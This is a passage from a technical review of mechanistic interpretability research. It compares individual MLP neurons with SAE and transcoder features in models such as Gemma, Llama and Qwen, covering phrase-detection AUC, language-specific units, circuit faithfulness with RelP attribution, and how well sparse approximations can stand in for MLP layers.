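AUC = ½ (AUC against "national security") + ½ (AUC against "social media")

A neuron that responds equally to the common word "security" in any context scores 0.5 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an overall AUC of 0.75. If it responds slightly more strongly when the word follows "social", raising the first score to 0.74, the overall AUC reaches 0.87, about what single neurons in Gemma 3 4B achieve.

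With more neurons, the score can be almost perfect. Suppose one neuron has the value 1 on "security" in any context, and another has the value 1 on any word that follows "social". Their sum is 2 for "social security" and 1 for every negative example, so the AUC is 1 although neither neuron represents the phrase. (Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons without giving k. Their layer-by-layer results for Gemma reach that level only with eight neurons.)

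A single neuron could reach an AUC of 1 while mainly responding to something else. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on "social security", 3 on the negative examples and 20 on knitting patterns. If the test contained no knitting patterns, the neuron would look like a perfect detector, but its strongest examples in ordinary text would be knitting patterns.

Such a detector would be almost useless in ordinary text. A phrase that appears 3,000 times in a billion tokens occurs about once every 333,000 tokens. A neuron active on 0.3 per cent of tokens, the average in Gemma 3 4B after thresholding, would fire about 1,000 times for every occurrence of the phrase.

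The same problem weakens the 113-task result. A high AUC shows that a neuron's activation carries information about a concept in a particular dataset, but not that the neuron mainly responds to that concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the neurons chosen for these tasks may only correlate with the concept and represent something else at their highest activations. They conclude that sparse probing is the wrong test of which concepts a set of units represents. They don't report checking the neurons' top examples for the 113 tasks, which would be an obvious next step.

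Features can be misleading in this test too. For the "living room" task, Kantamneni and colleagues examined the eight highest-ranked features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. One fired on mentions of living rooms, but another fired on objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on sentences in other languages by 0.024, so at least some of the other seven were responding to accidental patterns in the training examples.

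### How much the phrase test proves

Checking the top example is a strict test, because a neuron could respond to a phrase as its second-strongest meaning and still fail. The zero for Gemma therefore means that no chosen neuron has the phrase as its main meaning, but it does not show whether small groups of neurons represent it. The test also covers only early layers, where neurons may be most polysemantic.

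The result for features depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained with a Matryoshka objective, which trains nested subsets of the dictionary so that the first features must reconstruct the layer's output without the rest. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC, but its chosen features matched the phrase only 2.6 per cent of the time. Transcoders therefore don't always learn features that match phrases, and AUC is a poor guide to which ones do.

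It is also unclear whether the model itself processes these phrases as units, a question Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open. A transcoder could learn a feature for "social security" because the phrase is common in its training text, even if the MLP layer processes it through several more general neurons.

More neurons might narrow the gap. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each layer has 128 of these experts with 704 neurons each (90,112 in total), plus a shared expert that processes every token. The best routed-expert neuron for a phrase had that phrase in its top example 20.1 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the best feature in the Qwen transcoder. A separate result for the same model was 0.9 per cent. It is labelled only "neurons" and presumably covers the shared expert's 2,112 neurons.

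If a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted as separate units, Gemma 4's routed experts have about nine times as many units per layer as Gemma 3 4B. This supports the idea that dense models have too few neurons to give each phrase its own. But the number of neurons may not be the only cause. Routing could also help by keeping a neuron inactive on most unrelated text, and the two models also differ in size and training.

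### Neurons and features for particular languages

A language is a much broader concept than a phrase, and a model has many opportunities to represent it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with features from SAEs of the MLP output, looking for units specific to one of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

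For each unit, they measured the share of tokens on which it fires in each language, scaled these shares to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the scaled share for language k. A unit that fires equally often in all 15 languages has an entropy of 2.71, and one that fires in a single language has an entropy of 0. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found 540 language-specific features among about two million, mostly in the middle and late layers. Some were narrower than a whole language, such as an English feature for conversational text and another for formal writing.

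They then identified the language of new text by counting how often each language's units fired and choosing the language with the highest count. In Llama 3.2 1B, features did almost as well as fastText, a standard text classifier, and neurons did poorly. In Gemma 2, the gap between features and neurons was much smaller. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over languages.

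| Model | SAE features | Neurons | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.906 | 0.873 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 2 9B, without English | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.988 |

The neurons' small lead in Gemma 2 9B comes entirely from English, which the features never identified correctly and the neurons identified only 10 per cent of the time. English had the fewest features, and Andrylie and colleagues attribute this failure to the counting rule, which favours languages with more units. The SAEs' training data may also help explain why features had a larger advantage in Llama. The Llama SAEs were trained on text in five languages, and the Gemma SAEs mainly on English.

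Andrylie and colleagues also found that suppressing features had stronger effects than suppressing neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing the Portuguese features at the weakest setting raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 484 on Portuguese text and by at most 11 on any other language. Suppressing the Portuguese neurons raised it by only 4 on Portuguese and by up to 2.3 on other languages. Suppressing the Hindi neurons had little effect on Hindi, where perplexity rose by 0.5 from 9.9, and a larger effect on Turkish, where it rose by 20 from 61.5.

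However, the neurons in this study had several disadvantages. Andrylie and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its gate, σ(g_i), was above zero, and ignored u_i, which then determines the activation's sign. If a neuron's gate opens for both Hindi and Turkish, but u_i is positive for one and negative for the other, the neuron has opposite effects in the two languages, but this method treats them as the same. The steering experiment also ignored the sign of u_i when adding or subtracting a multiple of the neuron's down column, so an attempt to suppress a neuron could strengthen its effect instead.

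The selection rules also differed, since a feature had to be specific to one language but a neuron could count for several. The near tie in Gemma 2 is therefore fairly encouraging for neurons, and the poor result in Llama 3.2 1B is weak evidence of how well sign-split, thresholded neurons would do.

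## Are circuits built from neurons as small and faithful as circuits built from features?

The tests so far cover one unit, or a handful, at a time. Circuit tracing is used to find the whole group of units, or circuit, that produces a particular behaviour. A smaller circuit gives a person fewer units to interpret. Earlier work found that features gave far smaller circuits than neurons, including in Gemma 2 2B. However, the "neurons" in that comparison were not the hidden units of the MLP layers, and the gap nearly disappears when those hidden units are used instead.

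### How to score a circuit

Each node in a circuit is a unit at a particular token position, so one neuron at two positions counts as two nodes. Each edge is the influence of one node on another.

Researchers test a circuit C by running the model with every node outside C fixed at its average value over a dataset. This is called mean ablation. It keeps those nodes in a normal range but removes their information about the particular sentence.

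Most of the evidence comes from subject-verb agreement. The model reads the start of a sentence and has to prefer the verb form that matches the subject. There are four templates:

| Template | Start of sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
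| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) for the correct verb minus its logit for the wrong one. Write m(M) for the average of this difference in the full model, m(C) for the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(C̄) for the average with the circuit itself ablated, and m(∅) for the average with every node ablated. Then

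faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4 with only the circuit intact and 2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3/4 and completeness is 1/4. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

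Both scores are ratios of averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can have a faithfulness of 1 without matching the model on any of them.

### The earlier result in favour of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that later studies build on. They treated SAE features as part of the model, estimated each feature's effect on the choice of verb, and kept the features with the largest effects. They then repeated the procedure with neurons.

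Circuits built from neurons were much larger than circuits built from features. In Gemma 2 2B, about 500 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while around 50,000 neurons were needed to account for half. In Pythia-70M, a small ungated model, the corresponding figures were about 100 feature nodes and 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated Gemma's performance, but it took thousands of ablated neurons to do the same.

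But Marks and colleagues use "neuron" as broadly as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does. They apply SAEs to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and they call the raw coordinates of those same vectors neurons. The 100-to-1 ratio in Gemma therefore shows how much SAEs improve on coordinates that have no special status, not how they compare with MLP neurons.

Error nodes also gave the feature circuits an advantage. An SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, and the error is a vector with thousands of entries. Marks and colleagues let a circuit include this whole vector as a single node. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the MLP and attention layers did less damage. *What is the functional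 role of SAE errors?*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the same problem in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the residual error nodes in an agreement circuit completely destroyed performance.

They also tested whether circuits are useful for repairing a model. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly, and then tested it on a balanced set. The Gemma classifier got 67.7 per cent of professions right, and its answers matched the person's gender 81.9 per cent of the time (ideally 50 per cent). Removing the 43 features most responsible for the gender signal raised accuracy to 80.8 per cent and lowered the match with gender to 53.7 per cent. Removing 43 neurons chosen the same way made both results slightly worse, at 65.1 and 84.3 per cent. This is the clearest practical advantage for features in a circuit study of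 Gemma, but the neurons were again raw coordinates. Arora and colleagues, who corrected the baseline for subject-verb agreement, did not rerun this experiment.

### Estimating each neuron's effect

Ablating nodes one by one would measure their effects exactly, but a model like Llama 3.1 8B has far too many neurons for this. Circuit studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients. If the estimates are poor, some unimportant nodes rank too high, and the circuit needs more nodes to include the important ones.

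The estimates start from pairs of sentences in which one subject is singular and the other plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The original sentence is x and the altered one is x′. The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a node's activation between x and x′ by the gradient of m with respect to that activation, measured at x.

This estimate can be very inaccurate if the effect levels off. Suppose a node's activation is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on the altered one, and m equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The true effect is 1. But the gradient is zero at an activation of 4, so the estimated effect is zero.

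Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the whole path between the two values. For a node with activation v, the steps are:

1. Record v(x) and v(x′).
2. Choose n evenly spaced values between them, v_j = v(x′) + (j/n)(v(x) − v(x′)).
3. Set the node to each value in turn and compute the gradient of m.
4. Multiply the average gradient by the change in activation:

IG(v) ≈ (v(x) − v(x′)) × (1/n) Σ_j ∂m/∂v, evaluated at v = v_j

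In the example with n = 10, the values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, fairly close to the true effect. More steps would bring it closer, but each step needs another backward pass. IG estimates can also be noisy in deep models.

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arora and colleagues arrived at the same method concurrently and applied it to individual MLP neurons. RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with the gradient of a simplified model, in which certain quantities stay frozen at the values they had on the original sentence:

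| Operation in Llama | Ordinary computation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | divides x by its root mean square | the divisor is a constant |
| SiLU | multiplies z by sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) is a constant |
| Attention | averages value vectors with weights that depend on the input | the weights are constants |
| Gating | multiplies the gate by the up projection | the gradient is halved |

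The simplified model gives exactly the same output as the real one on that sentence, because every frozen quantity has its true value. Only the gradients change. The score of a node is then

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m_frozen/∂v

With the first three rules in place, everything except the gated MLP is linear, and for a linear function an input multiplied by its gradient gives exactly that input's contribution. The gated MLP is still a product of two terms that both depend on the input:

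h(x) = s ⊙ (W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

where s holds the frozen sigmoid values. Doubling x quadruples h. By Euler's theorem for such functions, the inputs multiplied by their gradients add up to 2h instead of h.

For example, a neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 has a frozen sigmoid of 0.953 and an activation of 0.953 × 3 × 2 ≈ 5.7. The gradient with respect to g is 0.953 × 2, and the gradient with respect to u is 0.953 × 3. Multiplying each gradient by its own input gives 5.7 both times. The total is 11.4, twice the activation, so halving the gradients gives the correct total.

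Without this half rule, the attribution along a path would double at every gated MLP it passed through. After ten of them it would be 1,024 times too large, and neurons in early layers would seem far more important than they are.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the effects of swapping activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on Gemma 2 2B. But the researchers summed the scores over all the coordinates of a vector, so the results are better evidence that RelP finds the right layers and positions than that it ranks individual neurons correctly.

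RelP's advantage also varies between tests. Arora and colleagues ran it on the circuit-finding tasks of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, RelP and plain attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better version of IG and 0.74 for random selection. The main evidence for using RelP on neurons is therefore the circuits it produces, which Arora and colleagues score on the original, unfrozen model.

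### Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues reran the agreement experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with MLP activations as an additional set of nodes. For each template, they computed attribution scores from 300 pairs of sentences. Then, for many values of k, they kept the k nodes with the highest scores and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. The features used for comparison came from the narrower Llama Scope SAEs for the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream.

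Switching to MLP activations reduced circuit size 100-fold when integrated gradients was the attribution method for every set of nodes. Most of the apparent advantage of features over neurons therefore came from the choice of vector used for the neurons. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features to reach the same scores.

The attribution method RelP removed the features' lead over neurons. Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, and they were about as small as circuits built from features of the MLP outputs. RelP improved the scores of these features only slightly and did not help features of the residual stream. The tie therefore depends on an attribution method that helps neurons more than features.

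Better selection methods can help features too. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a procedure that learns which SAE features to keep by optimising an on-off switch for each one, instead of ranking them by integrated gradients. On tasks that included subject-verb agreement, it found smaller circuits that accounted for more of the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues did not try learned switches on neurons or features. With them, features might regain a lead, or neurons might improve just as much.

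Comparing circuits by node count favours features in one respect. Arora and colleagues followed earlier practice in allowing SAE error terms as nodes, and a single error node in Llama 3.1 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, because the neurons add up exactly to the layer's output. A neuron circuit therefore leaves less of the computation unexplained than a feature circuit with the same number of nodes.

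In a circuit made only of MLP neurons, the ablation applies just to the other MLP neurons. The attention layers still run and can carry information about the subject to the verb, so the 200 neurons may not be doing the whole task. The circuits of Marks and colleagues also had to include attention and residual-stream nodes, which is a more demanding test. The comparison between 200 neurons in Llama and 500 feature nodes in Gemma therefore does not show that neurons are better.

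The neurons in these circuits often have a plausible connection to grammar. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The important neurons at the subject and the preposition after it were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. For example, one neuron in layer 17 has its strongest positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. The important neurons at the last word before the verb were in very late layers and responded to whether the verb was singular or plural.

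Its automated description refers to "words indicating qualities or categories" but doesn't mention plurals. The researchers saw the connection only when they looked at the examples. They already knew they were looking for grammatical number, so some of the other interpretations could be too generous. Even so, the example shows that a short description can miss the property that matters in a circuit.

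The most important coordinates of the MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important MLP activations are spread more evenly through the model. This makes the circuit smaller and makes neurons more useful for following a computation from beginning to end.

### Gemma 2

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B using the Gemma Scope SAEs. The table compares circuits of MLP activations with the alternatives.

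| Model and method | SAE width | Compared with MLP output coordinates | Compared with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IG | 32,768 | about 100 times smaller | somewhat larger |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RelP | 32,768 | much smaller | about equal |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | about 100 times smaller | close, with features still ahead |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | much smaller | close, with features still ahead |
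| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | much smaller | "competitive" |

The first comparison holds up as well in Gemma as in Llama, but the second is weaker. Arora and colleagues describe neurons in Gemma 2 2B as approaching the performance of SAEs at both widths, so SAEs still perform better. They present the results as curves and do not state how many more neurons a circuit needs. For Gemma 2 9B, they call neurons competitive, which is compatible with a small gap in either direction.

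They also conclude that SAE width makes little difference to circuit size, but Gemma 2 2B is the only model on which they tested two widths. If this holds more generally, it would be evidence against the idea that neurons do well only because the SAEs they are compared with are narrow.

None of these comparisons includes transcoders. This is a significant gap because researchers mainly use transcoders for circuit tracing, and skip transcoders outperform SAEs on descriptions and prediction loss. Neurons that match SAEs may therefore not match the best available features. Researchers could run the same test with the public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

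### Without matched sentences

Agreement is an unusually convenient behaviour to study, because changing one word of a sentence produces a matched alternative. For most behaviours, nobody knows in advance which change to make. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the original sentences. The scores then compare each activation with zero instead of with its value on the altered sentence:

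RelP(v) = v(x) × ∂m_frozen/∂v

This is a harder problem because a neuron that is active on every sentence, whatever the subject, can get a high score. In Llama 3.1 8B, MLP activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other sets of nodes, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Setting ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages did not change the ordering.

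The result makes it less likely that neurons do well only because the matched pairs cancel out everything except grammatical number. But the test was not fully open-ended, because the sentences came from the same four templates and the score still measured the difference between a correct verb and a wrong one that the researchers had specified. Agreement may also suit neurons particularly well, since grammatical number is one of the most common distinctions in language and a model could plausibly develop dedicated neurons for it. Two-word phrases, for which Gemma 3 4B seems to have features but no dedicated neurons, would be much harder to explain with a neuron circuit.

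### The edges between neurons

To explain how 200 neurons work together, a circuit needs edges as well as a list of the neurons. Each edge has a weight that measures how strongly one neuron affects another.

Arora and colleagues use RelP for this as well. They multiply a source neuron's activation by the gradient of a later neuron's activation with respect to it, which gives the part of the later activation that comes from the source. They then convert this into a share of the final answer:

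flow(s → t) = (part of t's activation due to s / t's activation) × RelP(t)

If neuron t has an activation of 8, of which 2 comes from neuron s, and t contributes 4 to the logit difference, the flow along the edge from s to t is (2/8) × 4 = 1. Dividing by the activation also keeps a neuron's arbitrary sign from affecting the result.

Neuron s can influence neuron t both directly and through other neurons in the layers between them. Ordinary gradients include all of these routes, so they give the total effect of s on t. Blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between leaves only the direct effect.

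To test the edge weights, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them per sentence. They kept only the edges with the largest weights and scored the circuit as before. RelP with blocked gradients did best, reaching over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. RelP without blocking and a version of integrated gradients did worse at every circuit size.

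A graph with 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons, or 100 edges per neuron, is far too dense to read. The edge test shows which method finds better edges between neurons, but it included no feature circuits, so it doesn't show whether neurons have more edges between them than features do. This could matter because a circuit with equally few nodes could still be much easier to follow if each node had fewer connections. Transcoders are designed to make the connections between units simple, since part of each edge depends only on the weights.

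### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the best-known example of circuit tracing, from 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to study how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and the researchers found features for both steps. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 similar questions.

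They had no matched sentences here, so they used the unpaired version of RelP and traced back from the sum of the five highest logits. They included a neuron in the circuit if its score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum, but excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons.

From these, they picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match Anthropic's categories:

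| Group | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | one specific to English, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | one specific to English, one multilingual, one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | one mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | both in the middle of the path from city to capital |
| Say a capital | 4 | all have "capital" in their descriptions |
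| Say Austin | 3 | one for words ending in "un" |

Some of the neurons match their group only loosely. A neuron that responds mainly to Houston is in the Dallas group, and one for words ending in "un" is in the group that promotes "Austin". The group labels describe what the neurons seem to do for this question, which can differ from what they respond to most strongly elsewhere. The circuit may still be correct, but a reader who saw only the neurons' general descriptions would struggle to reconstruct it.

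To check each group's proposed role, the researchers multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, and looked at the model's answer. Changing any group except "state" changed the top answer, and the changes fitted the proposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. This suggests that the model represents the state separately from the instruction to name a capital.

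One neuron has a strong effect on its own. Arora and colleagues label it L23/N8079−, meaning the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23. Its description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals, and it has the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas in the Dallas question. The neuron therefore seems to contribute to the second step, from a state to its capital, across many states.

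This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a clear role in a computation, but weaker evidence that neurons are as good as features for this purpose. Anthropic's study used a different model, so nobody has compared neurons and features on this question in the same network. The researchers who chose the neurons also knew which six groups to look for. Another 234 neurons passed the same threshold but were left out of the diagram, and the steering experiments do not show how much of the answer the chosen 23 could produce without them.

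### Making the circuits readable

Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many units for a person to interpret easily. Feature circuits have the same problem. Marks and colleagues annotated a 223-node circuit in Gemma 2 2B for a single agreement template, and its faithfulness was only 0.21. With both kinds of circuit, a person has to sort the nodes into groups, which is slow and prone to wishful thinking.

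A follow-up by the same group, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automates this step for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method works in four stages:

1. Trace the circuit with RelP for a set of related prompts.
2. For each neuron, calculate how much of its activation comes from each earlier token and how much it adds to each possible answer.
3. Group neurons that resemble each other in both respects. A person chooses the number of groups.
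4. Have a language model describe each group, and keep the description that best predicts the group's behaviour.

The second stage replaces the usual method of interpreting a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly. That method leaves out weaker activations and tends to make people focus on the words just before the neuron fires. In *ADAG*, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share of the activation came from tokens further back.

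The third stage requires a neuron's inputs and effects to match those of its group, because neurons with similar inputs can push the answer in opposite directions. If one group contained both kinds, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher steered it. With 16 groups on the state-capital questions, 0.1 per cent of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 per cent for an ordinary clustering method.

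On the same questions, the researchers compared descriptions of eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", written by people and by language models. The score is the correlation between a group's actual behaviour and the behaviour a model predicts from the description. For which tokens activate a group, the average score was 0.779 for people and 0.774 for the language model. For how the group affects the answer, it was 0.648 for people and 0.812 for the language model. Some groups were still hard to describe. For the tokens that activate "say Austin", the language model's description scored 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the human one.

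*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a paper listed at ICML, describes a simpler approach in which a language model groups the features or neurons based on their descriptions. On a two-step capitals task, this recovered a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. The groups scored as well on automated measures of interpretability as those made by people.

These methods make circuits with many nodes easier to handle, whether the nodes are neurons or features. They also weaken one of the original reasons for preferring features, since a concept spread over ten neurons is much less of a problem if software can find the ten and describe them as one unit. But a good feature keeps its meaning in any text, so a researcher can reuse its description in the next circuit, while a group of neurons found on 50 questions about capitals has a meaning only within those questions.

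## Can a few active neurons stand in for the whole layer?

A circuit covers one behaviour, while a replacement model uses a few active units per token to replace the MLP layers on any text. Transcoders used to beat neurons easily at this. Shabalin and Piotrowski reversed part of that result by training one small matrix per layer for the neurons, but they did not do the same for transcoders.

### Matching the output or matching the predictions

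Reconstruction means matching the layer's output, and FVU measures how far an approximation falls short. Replacement means matching the whole model's predictions when the approximations run in place of the MLP layers. KL divergence measures this:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the original model gives to next token t, and q(t) is the modified model's probability for the same token. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models' predictions are identical, and 0.37 if the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the modified model gives them 0.5 each.

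The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of an output equally. Suppose a layer's output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Approximating the output as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 1 but discards the number they use, while (5, 1) gives a squared error of 25 and leaves the predictions unchanged. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* raises this problem for SAEs, where a feature's effect on squared error may not correlate strongly with its importance for the network's performance.

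Replacing many layers at once is also harder than replacing one, because each layer then receives an input that earlier errors have distorted.

### Anthropic's neuron baseline

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with transcoders in Anthropic's own models, mainly a small 18-layer research model. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders to minimise squared error. For the neuron baseline, they set every activation below a fixed threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds.

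The replacement test measured how often the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features, the two matched on 50 per cent of these tokens. That transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than thresholded neurons.

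This baseline put neurons at a disadvantage. Ameisen and colleagues observed that the residual stream grows through their 18-layer model, so one threshold could not suit every layer. If the model has gated MLPs, the rule also removes every large negative activation. The pruned model had no way to adjust for the missing neurons, whereas the transcoders had been trained to match the layer's output.

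### One trained matrix per layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski first confirmed the result on Gemma 3 4B. With only the top k sign-split neurons active and no training, KL was high and FVU was above 1. They then trained three corrections to the layer's output. In the table, x is the layer's input, y is its output with only the top k neurons active, and ŷ is the corrected output. The last column gives the number of weights each correction adds per layer of Gemma 3 4B.

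| Variant | Formula | Added weights |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | ŷ = y | none |
| Map | ŷ = W_recon y + b | 6.6 million |
| Map and skip | ŷ = W_recon y + W_skip x + b | 13 million |
| Map, skip and rank-1 terms | ŷ = W_recon y + W_skip x + Σ_i r_i (q_i · x) + b | about 118 million |

The sum in the last row runs over the active sign-split neurons, each with its own input vector q_i and output vector r_i. (Shabalin and Piotrowski describe these terms only in words, so the formula and the count are the most natural reading.)

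The map starts as the identity, and training adjusts it. It can help because the contribution of the discarded neurons is partly predictable from the neurons that remain. If the discarded neurons always contributed 0.5y, for example, multiplying y by 1.5 would recover the output exactly. The constant b can supply the discarded neurons' average contribution. But the map cannot restore information that is missing from y, so a low KL after this correction is evidence that the strongest activations carry much of what later layers need.

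Llama has no normalisation after the MLP, so the map amounts to a new down projection. Neuron i writes W_recon d_i instead of d_i, but it fires under the same conditions. A description of the text that activates the neuron therefore still applies, although the neuron's output direction is no longer exactly the one in the original model.

The other corrections make the replacement harder to interpret. The skip term passes information from input to output without going through any neuron. The rank-1 terms add more weights than the roughly 79 million in the original layer.

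Shabalin and Piotrowski trained each correction on the sum of two losses, scaled to similar sizes: the FVU at each layer and the KL divergence from the original model. Training took 10,000 steps on web text, or at most about 164 million tokens.

With the map alone, KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B fell below the transcoders', but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) stayed substantially higher. Adding the skip and rank-1 terms lowered FVU but not KL. The pattern also held in the Llama and Qwen models tested.

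Their two accounts of FVU differ slightly. Across models, they rank transcoders between the map alone and the map with a skip, so neurons with a skip would also reconstruct the output better than transcoders. For Gemma 3 4B, they say only that the extra terms close some of the gap. In either case, the natural comparison for neurons with a skip is the skip transcoder that Paulo and colleagues proposed.

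Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure in transcoders improves reconstruction but isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. The extra terms are indirect evidence for this, because they removed error that evidently made little difference to the predictions. This evidence doesn't show which transcoder features, if any, could be removed with as little effect on the predictions.

### How good are the transcoders' predictions?

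Shabalin and Piotrowski plot the scores of the neuron variants as curves and give exact figures only for transcoders. These are for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoder | Active features per token | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| TopK, with encoders started at neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Gemma Scope 2, low L0 | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
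| Gemma Scope 2, high L0 | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

The KL values are far too large for a change to one of the 34 layers, so they probably come from replacing every MLP layer. If they are in natural-log units, a KL of 0.77 means the modified model typically gives a token 46 per cent of its original probability, and a KL of 4.59 means it gives 1 per cent. Even the best of these transcoders is therefore a poor substitute for the original layers.

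A transcoder with a good FVU can still have a poor KL. The low-L0 Gemma Scope transcoder has about the same FVU as the TopK transcoder with 64 active features, but its KL is six times higher. The FVU figures for the two families use different targets, so small differences between them mean little. Initializing a TopK transcoder with neuron directions made its FVU slightly worse and its KL slightly better, which fits the idea that neurons capture what matters for predictions.

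The neurons' lead is more impressive when the transcoder they beat has a low KL. A KL below 4.59 is easy to reach, while a KL below 0.77 with 64 active neurons would be a much stronger result. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that Gemma 3 transcoders have a higher KL than comparable ones for Llama and Qwen, which they attribute to the extra normalisation. The comparison on Llama is therefore a harder test for neurons than the one on Gemma.

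### Did the transcoders get the same training?

The neurons and transcoders were evaluated the same way, on 200 batches of web text, excluding the first two positions of each sequence. Their training differed, because the neuron corrections were trained on KL, the measure on which neurons did better, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such step for the transcoders.

Public transcoders are mostly trained on reconstruction alone. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 on squared error and then finetuned "a select few" dictionaries with KL as well. A KL of 4.59 suggests that the low-L0 transcoder was not one of them. Their finetuning loss was

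L = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error. The factor α brings the two terms to the same size, and β sets how much weight KL gets. With β = 0, only the reconstruction error counts.

This recipe builds on work by Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Training an SAE on KL from the start is expensive, because every step requires running the rest of the model and computing gradients through it. Karvonen instead trains the SAE on squared error and adds a short finetuning phase at the end, with the loss

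L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

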